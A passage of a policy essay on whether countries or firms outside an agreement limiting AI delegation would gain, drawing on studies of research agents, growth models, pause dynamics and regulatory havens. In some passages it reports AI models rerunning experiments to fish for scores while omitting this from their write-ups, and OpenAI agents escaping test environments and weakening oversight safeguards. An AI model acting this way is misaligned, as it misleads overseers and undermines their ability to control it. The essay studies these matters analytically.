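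Even the full 1.9 speed-up is for a company where people still choose the projects and approve the results, so a party to a delegation limit could get most of it. By a rough application of Amdahl's law, if AI did its share 50 times faster, an overall speed-up of 1.9 would mean that about half of the process hadn't sped up at all. An outsider could drop the human judgment in that half, but it would still have to wait for experiments to run.

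Counting the code that agents write would give a much larger but misleading number. METR (2026) surveyed people who use AI tools and asked separately about speed (how long tasks take) and value (what they or their bosses would find worthwhile). A team that works twice as fast can gain far less than double the value if many of the extra tasks it finishes weren't worth doing.

### Work that no machine can score

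Agents do best when a program can score the result. Winsome Marketing describes an Anthropic experiment from April 2026 in which agents tried to close the performance gap between a weak model and a strong one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, designing every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production models.

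Agents have done much worse when they had no score to optimize. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one question per agent. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when data have drifted away from what a model learned. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional computing power and open access to the web. The original researchers graded the agents' papers from 1 to 6, as they would a conference submission, and gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

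The agents did all the engineering themselves. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. They failed on judgment, although before the trial 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered the question had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after weak tests on small datasets, and neither spent half of its model budget.

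The agents also had AI reviewers, which never accepted the papers in about fifteen rounds of self-review. The reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts considered fatal, but listed them beside minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats. A person who read the first review and told the agent to start again with better data might have changed the outcome with an hour's work. If so, full delegation was worse on this task than keeping that decision with a human.

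Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures.

In Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that neither had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while Sol's write-up left them out. A company with nobody to check the results would have adopted a useless method, believing it worked.

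Newer models had learned of the technique in training but still couldn't fully match it. In November, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work tasks, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

But the gap in judgment may be closing. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an internal experiment in which Claude and a human researcher each chose the next step at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude matched the researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. OpenAI's staff still credit people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but they say the company's coding agent helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In an interview with OpenAI, one researcher expressed "no confidence" that their edge in ideas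 would last.

### Whether approval is worth its cost

The closest thing to a direct test of human approval concerns small decisions. Claude Code used to ask permission before many of its actions. The Daily AI Digest reports that Anthropic decided to make "auto mode", in which an automatic classifier approves most actions, the default for most subscribers in August. Anthropic's study of 1,053 people found auto mode at least as safe as manual approval, partly because users were approving 97% of requests anyway. The company says teams using auto mode ship about 25% more code.

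That 25% probably overestimates the advantage of delegation, because Anthropic sells the product, teams that switch early may differ from those that don't, and more code isn't necessarily more value. People also still set the tasks, so the figure doesn't measure full delegation. The 97% approval rate suggests that an approval rule won't protect human influence by itself. At ten seconds per request, a person would take almost three hours to review a thousand requests and would refuse about thirty. That review is worthwhile if one of the thirty would have deleted a customer database and the classifier would have missed it.

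Older evidence suggests that adding a person can make decisions worse. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Combining the two tended to help when the person alone was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better, presumably because people overruled good advice. AI has improved a great deal since those experiments, so it is probably now the better of the two more often. Where it is, requiring a human decision would make decisions worse as well as slower, and the parties would have to value human control enough to accept both.

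### The cost of errors

Errors reduce the gains from full delegation only if the delegator bears the consequences. OpenAI had to pause part of its training for two weeks after its agents escaped in July. In October the company disclosed that two internal coding agents had weakened the safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. Mistakes that weaken safeguards are especially dangerous under full delegation, because they make later mistakes harder to find.

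The episode also gives a rough measure of how much is lost through restraint. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its most capable models to more secure environments, and the computing power going to them fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved their work to other models, which made up about 85% of the lost computing use. Those models were less capable, so the company recovered less than 85% of the value, but limiting one activity can sacrifice much less than the activity was worth.

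The harm from AI agents' errors often falls on other people. California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped their test environments, and is asking a court to order safeguards. A company beyond the reach of such courts would bear less of the damage, so its private gain from full delegation would be larger even if its agents made just as many mistakes.

Checking takes time even when the agents are very good. On 6 October, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model, with formal, machine-checkable versions of many of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Mathematics is unusual because a computer can do most of the checking. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes eight cases in which agents updated old scientific programs.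 Much of the work in those cases moved from writing code to verifying results, which still required a scientist.

### Where full delegation wins today

Full delegation now works better than keeping human decisions where a machine can easily check the result and a mistake is easy to undo. This includes monitoring training runs, fixing research infrastructure, and running most experiments judged by a fixed score. One OpenAI team stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments because agents now solve most of those problems.

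Full delegation does worse than human decisions where success is a matter of judgment, where mistakes stay hidden, or where one mistake can cost more than years of savings. Choosing which research to pursue is still in this group. So are many of the decisions that an agreement would reserve for people, though quality may not be what matters most for those. Nobody can score a criminal sentence the way a program scores a training run, and a country doesn't lose exports because its judges are slower than a foreign court's software. The country pays for the slower courts out of its own budget, and outsiders gain nothing from its restraint.

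In lending, by contrast, a bank learns within a few years which loans went bad, so software can learn from the results. A bank outside the agreement also competes with signatories for the same customers. Full delegation probably already gives the outside bank an advantage on small loans, where the loan officer's time is a large part of the cost. It may not give one on large business loans, where one bad decision can cost more than the officer's salary.

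Management falls somewhere in between. A company's main decisions take few hours, so by Amdahl's law keeping them human would slow the company little, but everyone else may have to wait for them. They are also hard to score, and a bad one can ruin the company. On current evidence, requiring people to make these decisions would burden a company much less than requiring them to approve everything its agents do.

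Access to good agents doesn't guarantee that a company will use them well. OpenAI found that, among business customers, the 10% of firms that use AI most generated 8.3 times as much output per user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January. This measures the text and code that the models produce, not what the firms earn from it. The typical firms lagged because they were slower to reorganise their work, not because an agreement limited their delegation. An outsider would also have to reorganise its work before it gained anything from not waiting for human decisions.

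## When a lead becomes a decisive advantage

Full delegation probably already gives a bank outside the agreement an edge on small loans. The stronger version of the holdout argument holds only if such an edge grows into a decisive advantage. Bostrom defined a decisive advantage as one sufficient for "complete world domination", as the researcher Tom Davidson notes in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025).

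An actor can gain a lot without coming near a decisive advantage. A country that saved 1% of its output by letting software run its tax office would be 1% richer from then on but would grow no faster. A lead can also last for decades without becoming decisive. The American economy is about fifteen times as large as Russia's and about a thousand times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States can't dictate to either, because both can threaten nuclear retaliation.

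*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race to superintelligence and rates the winner's advantage on a scale from 0 (no advantage) to 1 (the winner takes everything). Some people expect even a short lead to bring an advantage near 1. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of only months could be decisive if AI improves explosively.

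### Growth that speeds up

Davidson looks for a peaceful route to dominance, in which one country grows until every other economy is negligible beside it. That can't happen if countries keep growing as they have recently. Their output has grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years, and two economies that grow this way at the same rate keep the same relative size. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one today and both grow at the same rate, it will still be eight times the size in a century.

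AI could change this if it did physical as well as mental work. A country can't use its output to make more workers today, except very slowly. If robots could build robots, it could turn output into labour and labour into more output, so that a larger economy would also grow faster. Davidson uses a simple hyperbolic formula for this:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is time, and k is the strength of the feedback. The growth rate is k times the current size, so an economy that has doubled grows twice as fast.

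Take two economies of size 1 and 0.9, and set k at 0.03, so that the larger one starts out growing 3% a year.

| Year | kt | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 15 | 0.45 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 0.9 | 10 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 100 | 8.3 | 12 |

The smaller economy follows the same path as the larger one, 3.7 years behind. That lag makes the larger economy 11% bigger at the start and twelve times as big by year 33. Most of the divergence comes in the last few years, so for three decades the smaller country would see little cause for alarm.

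Soon after year 33 the formula gives infinite output, which is impossible, so the argument depends on how fast growth gets before it hits a limit. In Davidson's example, a leader that is 50% richer and growing at 3% is 14 years ahead. If economies eventually double every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, and the leader ends up 128 times as large. If growth never got faster than a doubling every ten years, the same head start would make the leader only 2.6 times as large.

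Accelerating growth also makes one-time gains more dangerous. A country that became 11% richer by dropping human approvals would stay 11% richer under exponential growth, but under the hyperbolic formula it would have the head start shown in the table.

The effect on the parties depends on whether their rules break the feedback from output to labour. If a rule requires a person to approve every order a factory places, human work rises with output, so the number of people caps the economy and an outsider without the rule could pull away. Reserving criminal sentences and missile launches for people has no such effect, because a country doesn't need ten times as many sentences when it makes ten times as many robots.

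### What could hold the leader back

Countries that trade with each other grow together, so the formula applies better to trading blocs than to single countries. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it tried to outgrow everyone alone, the countries that produce the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to pull away.

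He thinks the United States or China might reach that point. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and a similar rise relative to everyone else would give the United States about 72% of world output, or China two thirds. This is weak evidence, since Britain's share grew only from 1% to 8%, and over four centuries. He also notes that the United States and its allies already have more than half. But his figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia total only 50.5%, so the bloc would lose its majority if any of them left.

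The same arithmetic could protect an agreement. If the parties produce more than half of world output and trade mainly with each other, outsiders will struggle to outgrow them, as long as the parties' own rules don't disrupt the feedback that drives their growth.

No country is self-sufficient. Advanced chips, for example, depend on firms in many countries, including ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade would cut every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and if its output then doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. The leader could also cut its trade ties gradually, or threaten to cut them to get better terms. Davidson therefore isn't convinced that dependence on trade would stop a leader from gaining a decisive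 advantage.

He takes technological diffusion, the spread of inventions between countries, much more seriously. Copying is easier than inventing, and Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technology. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, the announcement alone made similar systems easier to build. A foreign buyer can also take a robot apart to learn how it was made.

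The leader's own companies would also want to spread the technology. AI that can design a better factory is worth most to someone who has factories, workers and raw materials, and most of those are outside any one country. American AI companies would therefore compete to advise German manufacturers, and German workers would build the new robots in Germany. To stop this, the U.S. government would have to forbid some of its companies' most profitable sales.

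Davidson can imagine two situations in which a government would do that. A small group might seize power with the help of obedient AI systems and set out to dominate the world, or the United States and its allies might try to outgrow authoritarian countries. American policy currently both spreads the technology and restricts it. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* describes a strategy of establishing global dominance through technology exports, but the government also restricts exports of advanced chips to China. Anthropic has urged America and its allies not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

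The evidence so far suggests that AI capabilities spread between countries. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion, without gaining a durable lead in capability. In 2025, private AI investment was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, yet The Next Web (2026) put the performance gap between their best models at 2.7%.

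A last objection is that outgrowing others sets a dangerous precedent. If 51 of 100 equal actors form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Actors who foresee this might refuse to form the bloc. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a government can stop part of its own country from splitting off. The second reply is weaker if AI does most of the labor, because a government that no longer depends on its population may have less power over the people who own the machines.

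Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it had more than half of world output and made a deliberate, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He doesn't know whether any country would make that effort. He adds that a temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth.

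### Small states and single companies

Some readers think Davidson gives diffusion too much weight. They argue that if the leader's economy were changing 100 times faster than normal, a human engineering team would still need two years to copy a product that takes two years to copy today, and by then the product would be long out of date. Leaks would also dry up once AI systems did the research and few humans knew the secrets. At that speed, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary progress, and even a country the size of Israel might outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

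Davidson replies that the engineers would have AI too. Copying should speed up about as much as inventing, because a copier starts with clues. So the dispute is mostly about whether everyone else would have comparable AI during the few months that mattered. It also depends on a hundredfold acceleration, which is far above anything observed. METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration for Anthropic's models in October, and at that speed a six-month lead amounts to less than a year of ordinary progress.

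A company would need even more to go right. Davidson supposes that one company has a monopoly on the best AI for nine months and starts with $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after the nine months. If it doubled once a year, which was Davidson's estimate for the period just after AI matches people at nearly all work, it would have only $1.7 trillion. He later decided that faster doubling was more plausible, because the company's AI might first improve itself a great deal.

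A single company does have the advantage over a country that it can refuse sales that would help its rivals, whereas a government has to stop many competing firms from making them. But the company would need its suppliers' cooperation. A supplier such as ASML could demand a large share of the profits, or wait a few months and deal with the next company to catch up. The company's own government would also have strong reasons to step in before the company owned more industry than the rest of the world combined.

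### Wealth and military power

Even an enormous economy might not dominate a country with nuclear weapons. Before such weapons existed, a state's safety depended heavily on its size, because a larger economy could field a larger army. But a state that can retaliate after a nuclear attack can protect itself with a small fraction of its enemy's wealth. To dominate such a state, an outsider that fully delegated to AI would need more than wealth. It would have to find hidden submarines, intercept missiles or otherwise remove the threat of retaliation. Davidson responds that an economy far enough ahead of all others would probably find a way to do this.

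*Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts that anyone will get far enough ahead to gain a decisive advantage. Very advanced AI might give its owner such an advantage over rivals that still had today's models, but not over rivals only slightly behind. The paper also notes that companies can't yet stop foreign governments from stealing their models, which would let a rival catch up quickly. It also considers the view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons such as drones, which better software can't replace.

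Most outsiders are unlikely to gain a decisive advantage by delegating to AI. Doing so seems to require either a sudden acceleration in growth or a weapon that defeats nuclear deterrence, and rivals that fail to copy it in time.

### A steady gap in growth

A less dramatic possibility is that full delegation lets a country grow a few percentage points faster each year. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045 in two scenarios. In "Tool World", AI only helps people work. In "Agent World", AI agents replace workers and researchers and can multiply as computing gets cheaper. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different assumptions because nobody knows how productive such agents would be or how much computing power each would need.

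Without AI, the economy grows 1.8% a year. Tool World grows 2.0%, and Agent World grows 5.8% on average. The report's headline figure of 3.8 points is the gap between Agent World and Tool World. Agent World grows 4.0 points faster than an economy without AI.

The report also says that Agent World's economy is about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's by 2045. That ratio is an average pulled up by a few runs with explosive growth. Growing at 5.8% a year instead of 2.0% for 20 years would make an economy only 2.1 times as large, and Agent World's median growth rate of 4.6% gives a ratio of about 1.65. Tool World grows faster in about 2% of runs.

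Suppose an outsider grows at 5.8% and everyone else at 2.0%.

| Outsider's share of world output at the start | Share after 20 years | Years until it has half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | about 80 |
| 20% | 34% | 38 |
| 25% | 41% | 30 |

Even an outsider as large as the United States or China would not reach half of world output within 20 years, and Davidson's argument could begin to apply only at that share. The table probably overstates the outsider's gains, because Sytsma's model leaves out trade and diffusion, which would help the others keep up. But a country that saw a rival double in relative size in 20 years would be under great pressure to leave the agreement, even if the rival never dominated anyone.

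Tool World is also stricter than most limits on delegation would be. Its AI can't do any job by itself, whereas a party could let agents do nearly all the work and keep a few decisions for people. In the model, the growth advantage is small when agents make up less than a quarter of the research workforce and enormous when they make up more than 90%. A party could exceed 90% and still have people choose the projects. The 3.8 points are therefore closer to what a party would lose by banning autonomous agents than to what it would lose under a narrow limit.

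Sytsma also estimates that, counting only the period to 2045, safety would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times one year's output to justify choosing Tool World anyway. The report calls this a low bar if the alternative carries a risk of human extinction. The model assumes that every agent is safe and does what people want, so a real government would have to subtract accident losses from the gains.

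Davidson concedes that most economists don't think AI will greatly accelerate growth. Sytsma cites Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would add 0.10 to 0.16 points over a decade, and William Nordhaus's 2021 conclusion that runaway growth wasn't imminent. If an outsider got an extra 0.15 points of growth a year from AI and the parties got nothing, it would be 3% ahead after 20 years. Both estimates predate agents that finish hours of work on their own, so they may well be too low. But the bottlenecks behind such scepticism remain, since agents still have to wait for experiments, construction and customers.

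### How long a restrained leader stays ahead

The discussion so far has covered an outsider pulling away from parties that started level with it or behind it. In AI, the most likely parties include the leader. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, reports that on 8 September US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His argument is much stronger if China would catch up in weeks than if it would take years.

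Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but didn't enforce the pause on anyone else, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The six-month estimate is close to the gap measured by Epoch AI, which found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Later reports seem to disagree about which way the gap is moving. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3% in October, the lowest on record. In November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Both could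 be true, because a 3% gap can take many months to close if progress on a test slows near the top of its scale.

The number of months between two countries' models is also a poor guide to how long a paused leader stays ahead. A follower advances partly by copying the leader, so once the leader stops, the follower slows as it runs out of things to copy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this effect. Suppose the leader has been gaining 1 point of capability a month, and the follower, 6 points (six months) behind, has kept pace by gaining 0.2 points from its own research and 0.8 from copying. If copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, here about 13%, then six months after the leader halts, the follower is still 1.9 points behind. It catches up only after twelve months.

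In general, let G be the gap when the leader halts, *a* the follower's own research speed, and *d* the share of the remaining gap that copying closes each month. The follower catches up after ln(1 + *d*G/*a*) / *d* months. Without copying, it catches up after G/*a* months, which would be six months in the example if the follower's own research had been fast enough to keep pace.

Gan takes the twelve-month figure from a judgment by the AI Futures Project, so the model isn't independent evidence for it. The model estimates that this figure implies the follower got 81% of its initial progress by copying. A follower that relied less on copying would catch up sooner. One that was six months behind, had as much computing power as the leader and copied nothing would need only 4.4 months to catch up.

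A pause by both countries also becomes less secure over time, because both keep buying chips. If the follower cheated from the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen models. If it first cheated after a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, even though the capability gap hadn't changed. In the paper's example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes too expensive after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, that point would come after almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement would never start. These dates depend on invented values for what each government stands to gain.

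The leader may not need to halt, however. In Gan's model, a leader that put less than 1% of its computing power into capability research, instead of the usual 50%, would stay ahead indefinitely, because copying could bring the follower close to the leader but not past it. The lead would become very small, and the result assumes that the follower's own research is slow. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) adds that a laboratory whose computing power keeps growing during a pause can move faster afterwards and regain some of the lost time.

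Being overtaken might not be decisive either. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, the leader complies throughout while the follower cheats from the first day. The follower passes the leader's frozen models, but then slows down because it has nobody to copy from. The leader restarts when the pause ends and, less than four months later, is still the first to build AI that outperforms the best human scientists in every field. The follower's temporary lead would be decisive only if the follower could use it to do something irreversible, such as disable the leader's data centres.

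These estimates concern pauses in AI development, and a limit on delegation would usually slow the leader much less. Reserving decisions on loans or court judgments for people wouldn't slow AI laboratories at all. If the limit also covered AI research and slowed it by 10%, the leader would lose about 1.2 months of progress a year relative to a rival that moved at the old speed, so a six-month lead would last about five years. The lead would last longer if the rival relied partly on copying the leader, because it would have less to copy as it got closer. But the lead would shrink faster if the rule slowed research more as AI got faster.

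## Countries that offer havens for unrestricted automation

A small country is unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world by delegating to AI, but it can become a haven and earn money by letting foreign companies delegate on its territory. A haven earns this extra income only because other countries have rules, so it would like the agreement to last, provided it doesn't have to join. A holdout that wants power for itself would keep delegating even if no foreign companies came.

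Havens and great powers that refuse to sign call for different kinds of pressure. A great power that values what AI does for its army or economy may accept lost trade to keep it. A haven has nothing to offer customers if using it bars them from doing business in the countries with rules.

### Four ways to use a haven

Suppose a group of countries requires a loan officer to decide every consumer loan, and a lender in one of them wants to save the $10 this costs per application. It could register in a haven, host its AI there, have a subsidiary there make the decisions, or lend online from there to customers at home. Whether any of these would work depends on how the countries wrote their rule.

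| What the lender does in the haven | If the rule covers companies registered in a party | If the rule covers loans to a party's residents |
|---|---|---|
| Registers the company | Rule no longer applies | Rule applies |
| Hosts the AI | Rule applies | Rule applies |
| Has a subsidiary decide | Lender can argue that it only bought a service | Rule applies |
| Lends online from there | Rule doesn't apply | Rule applies, but is hard to enforce |

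Whether the EU's AI Act applies depends largely on where the customers are. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian explain in *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) that it covers AI systems sold or put into service in the EU, systems whose outputs are used there, and anyone based there who deploys one. It therefore covers a Paris bank that uses an AI system hosted in a haven to make lending decisions. Hosting abroad may also expose a company to more regulators. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, notes that the country where a data centre stands, the operator's home country and the users' country may all claim authority over it.

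Fines under the EU AI Act reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue. That is a serious threat to a company with large sales in Europe, but an online lender with no office, staff or bank account there can ignore a fine. Regulators would then have to act against the payment companies and app stores that connect the lender to its customers.

A rule about customers also doesn't cover firms whose AI output never crosses the border. A shoe factory in a haven might let AI do all its purchasing, hiring and pricing, and export only shoes. Its customers abroad receive nothing an AI rule would cover, though AI may make the shoes cheaper. The parties could respond only by restricting the goods. In countries that have no rule, they also couldn't stop a haven's lenders from taking business from the parties' banks.

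Some firms won't need a haven. Yew and colleagues use the word "avoision" for conduct that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. One of their examples is the human veneer, a person whom a firm adds to an AI system so that it can argue the system isn't autonomous. This is a prediction, because the Act is too new for much evidence of how firms evade it. But a lender would find it easier to employ a clerk who approves all the system's decisions than to move abroad.

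### Flags of convenience

Shipping has had havens for a century. Every merchant ship must be registered in a country, whose flag it flies and whose government is mainly responsible for its safety. Some countries offer their flags, known as flags of convenience, to foreign owners, who may want lower taxes, cheaper crews or lighter rules. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands run the largest such registries.

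Countries with busy ports agreed to inspect visiting ships whatever flag they flew, rather than wait for those registries to become stricter. The Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU) joins 28 maritime authorities, nearly all European, though it has suspended Russia's. Its inspectors can hold a ship in port until the owner repairs it, and can ban ships from the region's ports. In 2025 they carried out 16,474 inspections, found faults in 60% of them, detained ships 688 times and issued 19 bans, according to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

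The Paris MoU ranks flags by their ships' detentions over three years. From 2023 to 2025, 3.2% of inspections of ships registered in the Marshall Islands led to detention, compared with 4.4% for Liberia, 5.9% for Panama and 1.3% for Norway. All four are on its White List of good performers. Cameroon, at 32%, is at the bottom of the Black List. Ships under a White List flag can qualify as low risk and so face fewer inspections, which gives a registry a commercial reason to keep unsafe ships out.

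This is encouraging, although we can't tell from the figures how the big registries would have behaved without inspections. Their ships still account for about a third of the inspections, so flags of convenience have survived. Port inspection has made it harder for owners to save money on safety, but they still benefit from lower taxes. An agreement to limit delegation could accept a similar result, letting companies register wherever they like as long as people make the required decisions.

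Port inspection misses ships that never enter a port, and the Paris MoU warns that substandard ships increasingly pass through its members' coastal waters without stopping. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes a growing number of "false flag" ships, which fly a country's flag without its knowledge and have no genuine registration. According to Shipping Telegraph, the MoU's leaders conceded that port inspection has inherent limits against such ships.

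An online lender is more like these ships than like a container ship, which has to unload at a port. It delivers its product over a network, and the closest thing it has to a port is the bank or payment company that moves the money. Inspectors can also more easily test whether a fire door closes than whether a loan officer really makes the decisions.

### The global minimum tax

Governments have taken a different approach to tax havens. PKF's *Pillar Two in 2026* explains that, under the global minimum tax, corporate groups with revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15% in every jurisdiction where they operate. If a haven charges less, other governments may collect the difference.

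Suppose a French group earns €100 million in a haven that taxes it at 5%. It pays €5 million there and owes another €10 million, ignoring an allowance for staff and buildings. The haven can collect the €10 million itself through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, France can collect it under the income inclusion rule. If France had stayed out of the system, other countries where the group operates could collect it under the undertaxed profits rule. The group pays €15 million in each case, so the haven would only lose revenue by keeping its rate at 5%.

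This design doesn't require havens to join, and it gives them a reason to raise their own taxes. But it depends on the largest economies applying the rules to each other's companies. The United States had not adopted the system, and in 2025 Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the undertaxed profits rule to American companies. That June, the G7, which includes the United States, agreed to exempt corporate groups with a US parent from that rule and from the income inclusion rule. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the stated reason was that American law already taxes these groups' domestic and foreign profits robustly enough. Congress dropped the retaliatory tax.

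The 147 jurisdictions in the system accepted the deal on 5 January 2026, according to RegFollower, and it covers financial years from the start of 2026. The European Commission then confirmed that member states should apply it, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Pillar Two side-by-side arrangements* (2026). American groups must still pay domestic top-up taxes in countries that have them, as BDO's *OECD Releases Guidance on Side-by-Side System* explains. But if an American group earns €100 million in a haven with no tax and no top-up, other countries can no longer use those two rules to claim the missing €15 million. The group pays whatever American law requires. Such a haven can again offer a tax advantage to American groups, though not to French ones.

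RegFollower cites critics who say the arrangement gives powerful multinationals a special exemption and loses billions in revenue. Debevoise's *OECD Releases Pillar Two Guidance Introducing Side-by-Side Exemption for U.S. Multinationals* (2026) adds that other countries may apply for the same treatment. The United States held out and won better terms than the countries that joined without resisting, but the minimum tax survived and still applies to everyone else.

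A large state outside a delegation agreement could claim that its own laws already protect human decisions and ask the parties to exempt its companies. That claim would be harder to judge than a claim about tax rates, because there is no agreed measure of how much human control a law preserves.

The parties could still copy part of the tax design. A country that requires loan officers could charge foreign lenders $10 for each loan made to a resident without a human decision, the same amount its own banks spend per loan on the officer. This would remove the foreign lender's saving on labour, but it wouldn't put a person back in charge of the decision, and the lender would have an incentive to claim that a person had made it.

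### Havens and supervised trials

A haven gives anyone who brings business permission to delegate to AI, with no end date. A country that allows only supervised trials is not a haven, because each trial covers a particular product for a limited time, and somebody outside the company checks the results and can stop it.

Utah's experiments with AI prescriptions count as trials under this test. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a rule for one product only if the agency that regulates the industry also agrees, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026) gives the company Doctronic 12 months to run a system that renews existing prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician reviews the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs. After that, the AI prescribes on its own, and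 reviewers sample about 10% of its prescriptions.

In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne, Becker's Hospital Review reported that month in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI chooses from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample. For most later patients, no person approves the prescription before it goes out. This is full delegation in a very narrow area, and an agreement that covered medicine would need an exception to allow it.

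Utah could still gradually become a haven. Supervision is planned only to loosen as patient numbers grow, and a state that likes hosting the industry may be reluctant to end a trial. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* notes that the renewal scheme raises questions for pharmacies and providers that work across state lines. If patients elsewhere could get prescriptions through Utah, their own states' rules would matter less. Similar worries apply to the EU's regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test AI under a national regulator's supervision. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts that some developers will choose whichever country's sandbox looks least strict.

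Special economic zones, where a government suspends some of its ordinary laws, are closer to deliberate havens. Próspera, a private zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, lets businesses choose among foreign countries' regulations or propose their own, and has attracted companies selling experimental medical treatments. The same arrangement could suit a company that wanted no human managers. However, these zones depend on their host governments. Honduras repealed the law behind Próspera in 2022, and the zone has been in arbitration with the state since.

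Some governments automate their own work instead of selling others permission to automate. The United Arab Emirates plans to move half of its government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making". The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* says that ministers' performance reviews will consider how quickly they adopt it. The plan includes phases and assessments, but a minister judged on speed has little reason to report that a phase went badly. The country looks more like a holdout than a haven, since the state wants the automation for itself. It could also become a haven, because the Dubai Media Office lists services for businesses in the first phase. The announcements don't specify which decisions officials will keep, so "half" may cover many routine permits and few important judgments.

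Albania is a weaker example of a haven than its publicity suggests. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, a government chatbot, as the world's first AI minister, and said it would eventually evaluate public tenders. But AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* reports that a decree that month made Rama responsible for the virtual ministry. By August 2026 the government still hadn't fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Prosecutors suspect senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging other tenders.

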